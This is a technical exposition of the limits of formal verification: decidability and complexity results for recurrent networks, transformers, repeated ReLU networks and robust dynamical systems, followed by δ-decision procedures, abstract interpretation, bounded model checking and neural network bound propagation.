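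The same reasoning applies to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a fixed list of numbers after each symbol. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a network with D numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states (here 2ᵏᴰ) and no other memory. If such a network accepts any input, it accepts one with fewer symbols than it has states, because a longer input would return it to an earlier state, and cutting out the symbols in between leaves the final state unchanged. So a finite search can establish whether the network ever accepts, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs.

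A recurrent network with 25 numbers of 16 bits each has 2⁴⁰⁰ states, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Seth Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this limit to the estimated energy of that matter and multiplies by the age of the universe. Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise the total, because each one then runs proportionally slower.

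Lloyd also estimates that this matter can store about 10⁹⁰ bits, using every particle. Both figures are rough, but a factor of a thousand either way changes the size of machine that one could check exhaustively by only ten bits. Four hundred bits is 50 bytes, about enough to store a short sentence. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate is that the world's computers performed about 10³¹ operations in the two years up to 2001, enough to step through the configurations of a machine with 103 bits, or about 13 bytes.

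Halting is therefore decidable in principle for any real computer, but we can't check it in practice by waiting for the machine's state to repeat. A proof can still settle the question for a particular program. For example, a program that counts to 2⁴⁰⁰ and then stops would run for longer than the age of the universe, but anyone who reads it can see that it will halt.

### Searching for a bad input

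Under a time limit, some questions about a program are much easier to answer than others. We can find out what a program does on one input within T steps by running it, but we may have to search through the possible inputs to find out whether any of them makes it misbehave within T steps. There are 2ⁿ inputs of n bits, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs of 50 bytes. The search is finite even if inputs can be of any length, because a program can read at most T symbols in T steps. Without a time limit, both questions are undecidable in general.

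Complexity theory classifies decidable problems by how the work grows with the length of the question:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- **NP** contains the problems for which every yes answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For "does some input make this program misbehave?", the certificate is the input.
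- **EXP** and **NEXP** (also written NEXPTIME) are the counterparts of P and NP with exponential time in place of polynomial time. A NEXP certificate can itself be exponentially long.
- **EXPSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is *hard* for a class if one can efficiently convert every problem in the class into it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. Provably, no polynomial-time algorithm solves any NEXP-complete problem, and most researchers believe the same is true of NP-complete problems.

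The complexity class of a time-bounded problem can depend on how the time limit is written. A million takes a million strokes in unary but only 20 digits in binary, so a run of a million steps is no longer than the unary question but exponentially longer than the binary one. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether a machine accepts some input within T steps is NP-complete with T in unary and NEXP-complete with T in binary. If the question specifies the input, the binary version is EXP-complete. The work for any particular T is the same in both notations, but the binary version is harder because complexity is measured against the length of the question.

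### Rice's theorem for circuits

A Boolean circuit consists of AND, OR and NOT gates and turns n input bits into one output bit. It has no loops, so it always finishes, and trying all 2ⁿ inputs settles any question about what it computes. Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan looked for a version of Rice's theorem for circuits. They studied *counting properties*, such as "never outputs 1" and "outputs 1 for an even number of inputs", which depend only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1.

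Borchert and Stephan proved that every counting property that is neither always true nor always false is hard for UP, the class of NP problems in which a yes answer has exactly one certificate. Hemaspaandra and Rothe extended this to NP problems in which a yes answer has at most k certificates, for any fixed k. No one has found polynomial-time algorithms for all problems in UP. Whether such algorithms exist is closely tied to whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

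The analogy with Rice's theorem is only partial, because the result covers counting properties rather than all semantic properties. For example, whether a circuit outputs 1 when every input bit is 0 is a semantic property, since it depends only on what the circuit computes, but running the circuit once decides it. The corresponding property of programs is undecidable, because the run may never end.

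### Transformers

Large language models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence of symbols and then accept or reject it. An encoder represents each symbol as a list of numbers. In each layer, it updates the numbers at every position using a weighted average of those at other positions, an operation called attention.

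The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder accepts any input. Many safety questions take this form. For example, to check that a spam filter blocks every message containing a certain set of keywords, one can check whether the filter accepts any message that contains them all.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is undecidable for an idealised class of encoders. These encoders can use exact numbers of any size, receive each position's number, and use *hardmax* attention, which ignores all but the highest-scoring positions. Such an encoder finishes on every input, but the problem is undecidable because inputs can be of any length.

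The proof uses a tiling problem. Given a finite set of tile types and rules about which tiles can be neighbours, the question is whether one can build a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, that obeys the rules and has specified tiles at its first and last positions. No algorithm can decide this for every set of rules, because the rules can force each row to record the next step of a Turing machine. For any set of rules, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange construct a four-layer encoder that reads a list of tiles, row by row, and checks them:

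1. The first two layers calculate each tile's row and column from its position in the list.
2. The third layer compares each tile with the next one in its row and with the one in the same column of the next row. It also checks the first and last tiles.
3. The fourth layer combines the results and accepts only if every check succeeded.

The encoder accepts some input exactly if the triangle exists, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the tiling problem.

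Limiting precision helps only if the limit does not grow with the input. The numbers in this construction grow at most polynomially with the input's length, so the number of bits needed to store them grows only logarithmically. Satisfiability is therefore still undecidable for encoders with logarithmic precision. With a fixed number of bits, b, an encoder can distinguish at most 2ᵇ positions. After that, the position numbers start again or stay at their maximum.

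Satisfiability, the question of whether an encoder accepts any input, is decidable at fixed precision. If the position information repeats regularly, one can cut a stretch out of any very long input without changing whether the encoder accepts it. An encoder that accepts at least one input therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, which puts satisfiability in NEXP. For fixed-precision encoders whose position information can follow any pattern, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is decidable but NEXP-hard.

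Their undecidability proof does not cover *softmax* attention, which gives every position some weight and is the usual kind in practice. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax transformers too, even with only two layers and no information about positions. Such a transformer can test whether the numbers of times different symbols occur in its input solve a given polynomial equation. Some input passes this test exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide that for every equation. This construction also needs precision that grows with the input.

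A question about a small transformer can be decidable but infeasible to answer in practice. Bergsträßer and colleagues study fixed-precision transformers in which a position can find the most recent earlier position that matches it. Such a transformer can check that its input lists the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, because it can compare each number with the one before. By combining such checks, they construct transformers whose size grows only polynomially with n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 9, that is about 10¹⁵⁴ symbols, far more than the universe could store by Lloyd's estimate. They prove that satisfiability for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same inputs.

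### A small network applied repeatedly

Bournez and colleagues get similar results for a much simpler network by applying it repeatedly. The network takes four numbers between 0 and 1 and returns four more, which become its next input. It can have many layers of at most four neurons each. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks of this kind can do some calculations exactly. For example, ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) always equals the larger of x and y (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*).

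They study *reachability*, the question of whether a system can get from a given set of starting states to a given set of target states. For example, when a neural network controls a machine, we may want to know whether the machine can enter a dangerous state within a certain number of control steps.

Reachability is decidable for a single application of the network, even though there are infinitely many starting points. Once we fix which neurons output 0, the network becomes a linear function and the question becomes a set of linear inequalities. We can try every combination of neurons because there are finitely many. But the problem is NP-complete even with four neurons per layer.

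Applying the network repeatedly lets it simulate a Turing machine, with the tape stored in the digits of a number. Bournez and colleagues write this number in base 4, using the digit 1 for a tape symbol 0 and the digit 3 for a tape symbol 1. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. Binary would not work because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same binary number but would represent different tapes.

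Numbers that begin with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that begin with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. Because of the gap between these ranges, the network can read the first digit with the formula

1 + 8 ReLU(x − 1/2) − 8 ReLU(x − 3/4).

For x = 55/64, this gives 3. Multiplying x by 4 and subtracting 3 leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which encodes the rest of the tape.

One of the four numbers holds the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another holds the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape. To move the head, the network shifts the first digit of one of these numbers to the front of the other. A third number provides working space.

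The fourth number marks invalid starting points. In verification, the set of starting points is usually a solid region, such as all points within a small distance of some example. Most points in such a region do not represent a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, and neither 0 nor 2 is an allowed digit. A simulation that starts from such a point might reach the target by accident. The network therefore checks each digit before using it, and if the digit is invalid, it raises the fourth number above 0. That number can never fall again. The fourth number must be 0 in the target set, so the network can reach the target only through a correct simulation.

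Reachability is therefore as hard as the corresponding question about Turing machines. The table compares this result with Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange's result for idealised encoders when the question includes a maximum input length.

| How the question states the limit | Repeated network, limit on repetitions | Idealised encoder, limit on input length |
|---|---|---|
| In unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
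| In binary | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Estimating a number instead of deciding a property does not help here. Bournez and colleagues consider the lowest output that the network can produce from any allowed starting point within T repetitions. Approximating this output with an additive error below 1/4 is NP-hard when T is written in unary, NEXP-hard when T is written in binary, and undecidable when T has no limit. If smooth functions replace ReLU, the problem with T in unary is still NP-complete when a small tolerance is allowed.

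The undecidability result depends on exact arithmetic. Each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies any error in that number by 4, so after k removals the error is 4ᵏ times as large. A 64-bit number has room for only 32 base-4 digits. With four such numbers, the network has at most 2²⁵⁶ states, or about 10⁷⁷, so reachability is decidable, but there are far too many states to search exhaustively.

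These are worst-case results about networks that Bournez and colleagues designed to be hard to check. They do not show that typical trained networks are equally hard to check, and the verifiers used in practice do handle some trained networks. Bournez and colleagues suspect that reachability becomes easier if the network can never increase the distance between two points, because it could not magnify the later digits to read them.

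### Programs with external storage

One objection is that many programs don't have a small, fixed memory. A program with network access can rent more storage, save files on other computers, or run code there, so we can infer little about what it can do from its own m bits of memory.

Language models are an example. A model reads a limited amount of text at a time, its context window. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that the window acts as memory. If the window grows with the input, a transformer with a fixed number of bits in its parameters can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to the window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object to calling transformers Turing-complete on the strength of such results, because a deployed model has a window of fixed size. They argue that its power depends on what the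 surrounding software does when the text no longer fits:

- If the software replaces older text with a short summary, the system has only a constant amount of memory.
- If the software adds new text to the end of a stored sequence and moves the window along it, the system can use memory proportional to the length of its input.
- If the software can run programs, for example in Python, the whole system is Turing-complete, whatever the transformer does.

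A time limit makes the question decidable even when memory is unlimited. In T steps, a program can use at most T storage cells, wherever they are, and receive at most T symbols from other computers. One can treat those symbols as part of the input and check whether any sequence of replies would make the program misbehave within T steps. This doesn't require knowing how the other computers work, but it may raise false alarms about replies that no real server would send. If the program starts a second program on another computer, one also has to check what the second program does.

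The search is finite but enormous, since 50 bytes of replies allow 2⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. Setting T to 10¹²⁰ would cover everything any program could have done since the Big Bang. That number has only 399 binary digits, so the question is short to write down. It is also decidable, but in general no computer could answer it.

A shorter time limit is more practical, but it leaves out whatever happens afterwards. An operator can avoid this problem by stopping the program at the limit and restarting it from the same initial state, but only if the restart also erases everything the program has saved elsewhere and stops anything it has started on other computers.

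## Allowing a small tolerance in the question

A time limit makes a question decidable by leaving only a finite number of cases. But a question about real numbers, such as temperatures or speeds, has infinitely many cases even between 0 and 1. Allowing a small *tolerance*, written δ, can make many such questions decidable. The procedure must be right in clear cases but may answer either way in a narrow range of borderline cases, whose width depends on δ.

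Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide, without any tolerance, every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparisons. Adding the sine function makes the problem undecidable. Because sin(πx) equals 0 exactly when x is a whole number, we can use sine to state that a polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

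### Computable functions of real numbers

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so a program cannot read all of them before returning a result. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, therefore use a standard definition based on approximations. A function f is *computable* if some program, given any i, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁱ of f(x). The program may read x to any precision, but it must stop after finitely many reads.

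Every computable function is continuous. A program that stops after reading x to 50 binary places gives the same output for all numbers that match x to that precision, so f cannot jump between them. The function that equals 0 for negative numbers and 1 for all others is not computable, because however precisely a program reads the number 0, it cannot rule out that the number is slightly negative. Most familiar continuous functions are computable, including sine, the exponential function, maximum and minimum.

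How precisely a program must read x depends on the function's *modulus of continuity*, a function m such that inputs differing by less than 2⁻ᵐ⁽ⁱ⁾ give outputs differing by less than 2⁻ⁱ. For x² with x between 0 and 1, the output changes by at most twice as much as x, so m(i) = i + 1 and one extra binary place is enough. If x can be any real number, x² has no modulus that works everywhere, because near x = 1,000 the output changes about 2,000 times as much as the input. On a closed, bounded range, every computable function has a modulus that a program can calculate.

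### The δ-decidability theorem

Gao, Avigad and Clarke's theorem covers statements in which every variable has a bounded range, such as "for every x between 0 and 1, there is a y between 0 and 1 with f(x, y) > 0". The functions can be any computable ones, and "and" and "or" can join several inequalities. To *strengthen* a statement by δ, replace "> 0" with "> δ" throughout, which makes the statement slightly harder to satisfy. Given any such statement and any positive fraction δ, the algorithm always stops with one of two correct answers:

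- "True" means that the statement is true.
- "δ-false" means that the strengthened statement is false.

The grey zone consists of statements that are true but become false when strengthened. Both answers are then correct, and the algorithm may return either. The proof has three steps:

1. Turn the statement into a single number, α, by replacing "there is" with a maximum and "for every" with a minimum. In the example, α is the minimum over x of the maximum over y of f(x, y). If α is greater than 0, the statement is true. If α is less than δ, the strengthened statement is false.
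2. Calculate α with an error below δ/4. The modulus of continuity shows how fine a grid of points one needs to find a maximum or minimum this precisely.
3. Compare the estimate with δ/2. If the estimate is at least δ/2, α is greater than δ/4, so return "true". Otherwise, α is less than 3δ/4, so return "δ-false".

No algorithm can determine for every such α whether it is greater than 0, because α may be too close to 0 for any estimate made so far to distinguish the two. But the ranges "greater than 0" and "less than δ" overlap, so a precise enough estimate always shows that α is in at least one of them.

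### A worked example

Suppose that a program outputs x(1 − x) for an input x between 0 and 1. We want to know whether any output exceeds a threshold c, with a tolerance of 0.1. Two outputs never differ by more than their inputs do, because the slope of this function is always between −1 and 1. We evaluate it at six points:

| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(1 − x) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |

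Every input is within 0.1 of one of these points, so no output exceeds 0.24 + 0.1 = 0.34. Since the six values are exact, we can use a simpler test than the one in the proof. We answer "true" if the largest value in the table exceeds c and "δ-false" otherwise.

- **c = 0.1.** The value 0.24 exceeds 0.1, so the answer is "true". "δ-false" would be wrong here, because some outputs exceed even the strengthened threshold of 0.2.
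- **c = 0.3.** No value in the table exceeds 0.3, so the answer is "δ-false", meaning that no output exceeds 0.4. "True" would be wrong, because the largest output is 0.25, at x = 0.5.
- **c = 0.245.** The answer is again "δ-false", meaning that no output exceeds 0.345. This is correct, although the output at x = 0.5 does exceed 0.245. A grid that included 0.5 would give the answer "true", which is also correct.

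The grey zone is 0.15 ≤ c < 0.25. Reducing δ to 0.01 shrinks it to 0.24 ≤ c < 0.25, but the grid then needs 51 points. A grid with the same spacing in ten variables would have 51¹⁰ points, about 10¹⁷.

To guarantee that the output stays below c, one can put the tolerance on the other side by testing the statement "every output is below c". The answer "true" is then a guarantee, and "δ-false" means that some output is at least c − δ. The procedure is then a sound verifier that raises false alarms only when the largest output is within δ of the threshold. For c = 0.3, the six points above are too few, since they only give an upper bound of 0.34 on the output. With 21 evenly spaced points the bound is 0.275, which proves the statement.

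### The cost of an answer

A tolerance makes these questions decidable but not necessarily easy. Gao and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for statements of the form "there are values such that…" with functions such as sine and the exponential. The grid may have exponentially many points, but each point has a short description and is quick to check, so it can serve as a certificate.

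Engineers often describe motion with differential equations, which specify how fast each quantity changes. The theorem covers these too if the rates of change are *Lipschitz*, meaning that for some constant L, changing the input by any amount changes the rate by at most L times as much. The problem is then complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP. Solving even one such equation can be PSPACE-complete.

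Both results assume a limit on how deeply a statement nests functions. Each layer can magnify errors, so deep nesting can require far more precision.

### Why the range must be bounded

Gao and colleagues show that, for computable functions in general, the theorem fails if either the tolerance or the bounded ranges are removed. Both arguments take a program and define a number a, which equals 2⁻ᵗ if the program halts after exactly t steps and 0 if it never halts. This number is computable, since running the program for i steps determines it to within 2⁻ⁱ.

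The statement "a > 0" is true exactly when the program halts, so without a tolerance no algorithm can decide such statements for every program. With δ = 2⁻²⁰, running the program for 20 steps is enough. If it has halted by then, the answer is "true". If not, a is less than δ, and the answer is "δ-false". The tolerance here is a time limit and gives no information about what happens after step 20.

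The range of x matters in the statement "there is an x with ax = 1". If x can be any real number, this statement too is true exactly when the program halts, and the solution is x = 2ᵗ. A small tolerance does not help, because if the program never halts, ax is 0 for every x, which is far from 1. If x can be at most 1,000, the equation has a solution only if the program halts within nine steps.

These arguments use specially constructed numbers. Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that both restrictions are also necessary for statements that use only addition, multiplication and sine, but they left the question open.

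We also cannot always find out in advance whether a statement is in the grey zone. Gao and colleagues call a statement *δ-robust* if weakening it by δ, so that "> 0" becomes "> −δ", does not change whether it is true. They prove that no algorithm can check δ-robustness for every statement in an undecidable class. Such an algorithm would let us decide the whole class, because the δ-decision algorithm can find the exact answer for any δ-robust statement, and a statement that is not δ-robust must be false, since a true statement stays true when weakened.

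One can test both a statement and its opposite with smaller and smaller tolerances until one of the tests returns "true". This works unless α is exactly 0, in which case the testing never ends.

People who use numerical methods often assume that their problems fall outside the grey zone. Gao and colleagues give the example of Thomas Hales's project to verify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The project had to check thousands of inequalities, typically over several variables with bounded ranges. Numerical methods suit such inequalities when they hold by some margin.

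### dReal and neural networks

Checking every point of a grid is wasteful when one calculation can rule out a whole region. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, analyse a faster method called branch-and-prune, which their solver dReal uses. It looks for values that satisfy a set of equations or inequalities:

1. Start with a box that contains all allowed values of the variables.
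2. Calculate bounds on each function over the box, and cut away any part that cannot contain a solution. For example, if x = y², with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 4, all values of y above 2 can go at once, because their squares are greater than 4.
3. If no more cutting is possible, split the box in two and repeat with each half.
4. If a sufficiently small box survives, report that the problem has a solution to within δ. If nothing survives, report that it has no solution.

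A "no solution" answer is exact, because the method never discards a real solution. If the problem describes how a machine could reach a dangerous state within some number of steps, this answer proves that it cannot do so within that many steps. The other answer means that the machine could reach the state if some of the numbers changed by up to δ. Gao and colleagues argue that such a machine is hardly safe anyway.

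Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) describe an early application to neural networks in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*. They checked a small network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking using a 16 × 16-pixel camera image. Because it is hard to define mathematically which images show a lane marking, they trained a second network to generate an image from the car's distance and angle to the line. They joined the two networks and divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells. For each cell, they used dReal to search for an estimate that was wrong by at least 0.25 metres.

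If dReal finds no such case in a cell, it has proved a result about infinitely many images, which testing could not do. Working with two variables instead of 256 pixels also makes the search much easier. But the proof covers only images generated by the second network, which Serrano and colleagues trained on 10,000 images from a driving simulator. dReal cannot determine how well the result applies to a real camera.

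A proof also depends on what the solver assumes about functions such as sine. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (Platzer and Qian, 2025) says that earlier proof-producing methods added separate assumptions for each function, which users had to trust. Platzer and Qian instead define these functions by differential equations and derive their properties from one fixed list of axioms. They replace each function with a polynomial that is provably close to it, then decide the resulting statement exactly with an algorithm of the kind Tarski discovered.

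Bournez and colleagues show that allowing a tolerance does not remove the worst cases in network verification. They study networks whose neurons apply smooth functions such as tanh, for which even the decidability of exact verification depends on unproved hypotheses. In *δ-robust verification*, the correct answer is yes if some allowed input produces an output within δ of a target region, and no if every output is more than 2δ away. Either answer is accepted if the closest output is between δ and 2δ away.

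This problem is NP-complete even for networks with at most six neurons per layer. The proof starts from networks with four ReLU neurons per layer, for which verification is NP-complete. With two extra neurons per layer, a smooth network can approximate a ReLU network to within δ/4, an error too small to change the answer from yes to no.

### Reachability with noise

Exact reachability is undecidable for systems that apply the same function repeatedly, including the small repeated network that can simulate a Turing machine. Real machines are never exact, so one can instead let each step land anywhere within a distance ε of its exact result. With this noise, a system can reach everything it could reach before, and possibly more.

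A system is *robust* if sufficiently small noise makes no difference to reachability. More precisely, whenever the exact system cannot get from x to y, there must be some positive ε for which the noisy system cannot either. Asarin and Bouajjani proved in 2001 that reachability is decidable for several kinds of robust system. Blanc and Bournez (2023), in *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems*, extended this to a much wider class, including any computable Lipschitz function on a bounded box that turns fractions into fractions. The algorithm carries out two searches at the same time:

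- The first search runs the exact system from x and answers yes if it reaches y.
- The second search covers the box with finitely many small balls. It draws an arrow from one ball to another if a step from the first, with some allowance for error, could land in the second. If no path of arrows leads from x to y, the answer is no. Otherwise, it tries again with smaller balls.

If y is reachable, the first search finds it. If not, robustness guarantees that the second search succeeds once the balls are small enough. The second search also produces a region that contains x but not y and that the system cannot leave even with a little noise. This region certifies that y is unreachable. In a system that is not robust, both searches may run forever.

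The computation needed depends on how much noise the system can withstand. If n is the number of digits needed to write down x and y, and p is a polynomial, then Blanc and Bournez prove that reachability is in PSPACE when noise of size 2⁻ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ does not change the answer and each step is quick to calculate. An algorithm can work out the arrows as it needs them instead of storing all the balls, but it may still take far too long. With three variables between 0 and 1 and a precision of 2⁻⁵⁰, there are about 2¹⁵⁰ balls, or 10⁴⁵.

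Blanc (2026) proves in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* that this problem is also PSPACE-hard, so no fundamentally more efficient method exists unless PSPACE problems are easier than most researchers believe. Blanc and Bournez had already shown this for functions made of linear pieces, and Blanc extends the result to smooth functions and to systems that change continuously over time.

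The proof simulates a Turing machine that uses at most S squares of tape by storing the tape's contents in the digits of a number. Any two different configurations are then at least 4⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ apart, so sufficiently small noise never turns one into another. Without a memory limit, this gap shrinks towards 0 as S grows, so no fixed amount of noise is small enough. This is why the problem is still PSPACE-hard with noise but no longer undecidable.

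### Is undecidability an artefact of exactness?

Blanc and Bournez suggest that undecidability can informally be seen as "an artifact of the theory, that always assumes exactness". Bournez and Campagnolo had already described this idea in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) as a folklore conjecture that undecidability never occurs in realistic, noisy systems. The results on robust systems support the conjecture, but only for systems that stay within a bounded region and for particular kinds of noise.

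Bournez and Campagnolo note that researchers do not agree on what realistic noise is, and whether a question becomes decidable depends on the definition. Henzinger and Raskin proved in 2000 that important questions about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching remain undecidable under another definition, in which a system that allows one trajectory must also allow all those close to it. Asarin and Bouajjani also showed that, in general, no algorithm can determine whether a system can reach a target under every positive amount of noise, however small.

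Undecidability seems to depend more on unlimited memory than on exactness. A system in a bounded region can store unlimited information only in later and later digits, which noise erases. A system with unlimited room can store it in larger and larger numbers, which small noise does not affect. For example, Bournez and Campagnolo report that polynomial differential equations can simulate any Turing machine despite a fixed amount of error, so reachability for these equations is undecidable even with noise.

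Where the tolerance applies also matters. With no limit on repetitions, no algorithm can estimate the repeated network's lowest output even roughly. That result allows a tolerance only in the final estimate and keeps the network's arithmetic exact, whereas in Blanc and Bournez's results the noise affects every step.

Ordinary software fits the conjecture poorly because it branches discontinuously. A banking program may approve a payment if the balance is at least $100 and refuse it at $99.99. No computable function of a real number can jump like this, so the δ-decidability theorem does not apply directly. The program can still make the comparison exactly because it stores the balance as a whole number of cents. Digital hardware treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, so small electrical noise does not change the result. It is therefore fairly accurate to describe computers as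 exact, but not as having unlimited memory.

Even in continuous systems, a tolerance may be hard to use over many steps. If each step can magnify an error by a factor of L, then k steps can magnify it by up to Lᵏ. If L = 2, then 50 steps can magnify an error about 10¹⁵ times. In a calculation, 50 extra bits of precision make up for this, and a million steps would need about a million extra bits. But extra bits do not reduce the error in a measured starting value. If a sensor is accurate to one part in a million, 20 doublings can make its error cover the whole range of possible values.

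## Guaranteed bounds on what a program or network can output

With a tolerance, either answer is acceptable in borderline cases. In safety work, it is often better for a verifier to err only on one side, so that it may raise a false alarm but never misses a fault. Such a verifier can compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every behaviour a program can show and possibly others it cannot. The program is safe if nothing in the set is dangerous, and it may be safe even if something is, because the dangerous behaviour may be one the program cannot show.

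### Abstract interpretation of a loop

*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, runs a program on descriptions of sets instead of single values. The simplest description of a set of numbers is an interval. Consider this program, in which x is a whole number:

1. Set x to 0.
2. While x is less than 100, add 3 to x.
3. Divide 1 by x − 101.

The loop increases x from 0 to 102 in steps of 3, so the program divides 1 by 1. An interval analysis computes an interval that contains every value x can have when the program tests whether to continue the loop. It starts with [0, 0]. After one pass x can also be 3, so the interval grows to [0, 3]. The next pass extends it to [0, 6], and so on.

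If the loop's limit were a billion, this would take a very long time, and for a loop without a limit it would never end. *Widening* avoids this by replacing a bound that keeps moving with infinity, which here gives [0, ∞). The analysis then checks whether another pass adds anything new. Adding 3 to the numbers in this interval that are below 100 gives numbers from 3 to 102, which the interval already contains, so it covers every value of x at the test, however many times the loop runs. Each variable has only two bounds, and each can jump to infinity only once, so the analysis always stops.

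Widening loses information, but one more pass can recover some of it. At the test, x is either 0 or a number from 3 to 102, so [0, 102] is also a valid interval. The loop ends only when x is at least 100, which leaves [100, 102] for x and [−1, 1] for the divisor. Since [−1, 1] contains 0, the analysis warns of a division by zero, which is a false alarm because x is never 101.

An analysis that also records remainders would find that x is always a multiple of 3. The only multiple of 3 in [100, 102] is 102, so the alarm disappears. For other programs, the analysis must record other details, such as how two variables are related. Cousot and colleagues' result on sound verifiers implies that no finite list of such improvements removes every false alarm.

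### Bounded model checking

*Bounded model checking* avoids false alarms by examining a limited number of passes through a loop exactly. It copies the loop body k times, translates the result into a logical formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that causes a fault. Any fault it finds is real, because the solver also provides the input that triggers it. If it finds none, the program has no fault within k passes but may have one later.

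The loop above takes 34 passes. With k = 10, the check never reaches the division. With k = 34, it shows that the divisor is 1 and that the loop ends without a 35th pass, which proves the program safe. But if the user rather than the programmer chose the limit, any fixed k would cover only some of the possible limits.

An argument by induction covers them all. x starts as a multiple of 3 and stays a multiple of 3 after each pass, so it can never be 101 unless it overflows. *k-induction* automates such arguments, using k consecutive passes instead of one. ESBMC-kind, which combines k-induction with bounded model checking, came second to CPAchecker in the 2026 edition of SV-COMP, an annual software verification competition, in the category for checking whether C programs can reach an error.

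### Interval bounds for a neural network

It is less obvious what to verify about a neural network than about a program. Bollig points out that if we could define mathematically which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need a network to recognise them. But we can define robustness, which means that small changes to a picture do not change the network's answer. To check this, a verifier has to bound the network's output over a region of inputs, such as all pictures in which every colour value is within 1/255 of its value in a given picture.

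An ordinary feed-forward network has no loops, so an interval analysis can go through it layer by layer without widening. Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1.

ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each of the two neurons outputs a number in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts their sum in [0, 2]. But f(x) is the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. The interval method treats the neurons as independent, although they can never both be positive.

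Splitting the input range at 0 gives the exact output range, [0, 1]. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs a number in [0, 1], so their sum is in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same result with the neurons' roles reversed.

### Linear relaxation

*Linear relaxation* bounds each neuron by straight lines instead of constants, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When we add these lines, x cancels, so the sum of the two neurons is at most 1. Since neither neuron can be negative, we get the exact range [0, 1] without splitting.

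Straight lines are not always enough. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1), with x between −2 and 2.

This function is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 2 at x = 1, and then stays there.

| Method | Bounds on g(x) |
|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 3] |
| Best straight-line bounds | [−0.25, 2.25] |
| Straight-line bounds after splitting at x = −1 | [0, 2] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

The upper bound of 2.25 comes from replacing the first neuron with a line above it, 0.75x + 1.5, and the second with a line below it, 0.75x − 0.75. Their difference is 2.25 for every x. If we split the inputs at x = −1, the first neuron is exactly x + 1 on the right. The line x − 1 is never above the second neuron, so g(x) is at most (x + 1) − (x − 1) = 2 there. On the left, both neurons output 0.

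*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in deeper networks. *Linear bound propagation* starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer with its straight-line bounds, until it has bounded the output by a linear function of the inputs. A linear function is easy to minimize over a box, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

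### Branch and bound

Verifiers combine these bounds with splitting in a method called *branch and bound*. Suppose we want to prove that an output is positive for every input in a region:

1. Calculate a lower bound on the output. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, choose a neuron and split the problem into two cases, according to whether the neuron's input is above or below some value.
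3. Calculate a new bound for each case, and discard the cases in which it is positive.
4. Keep splitting the remaining cases until none are left or time runs out.

A separate search usually looks for a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

A ReLU neuron should be split at 0, because it is linear on either side. For curved functions such as sine, the best place to split depends on the range of the neuron's input, so Shi and colleagues calculate good splitting points in advance and store them in a table. On one network of sine neurons, their method raised the share of verified cases from 4 to 60 per cent. It also handles multiplication between neurons, which occurs in transformers.

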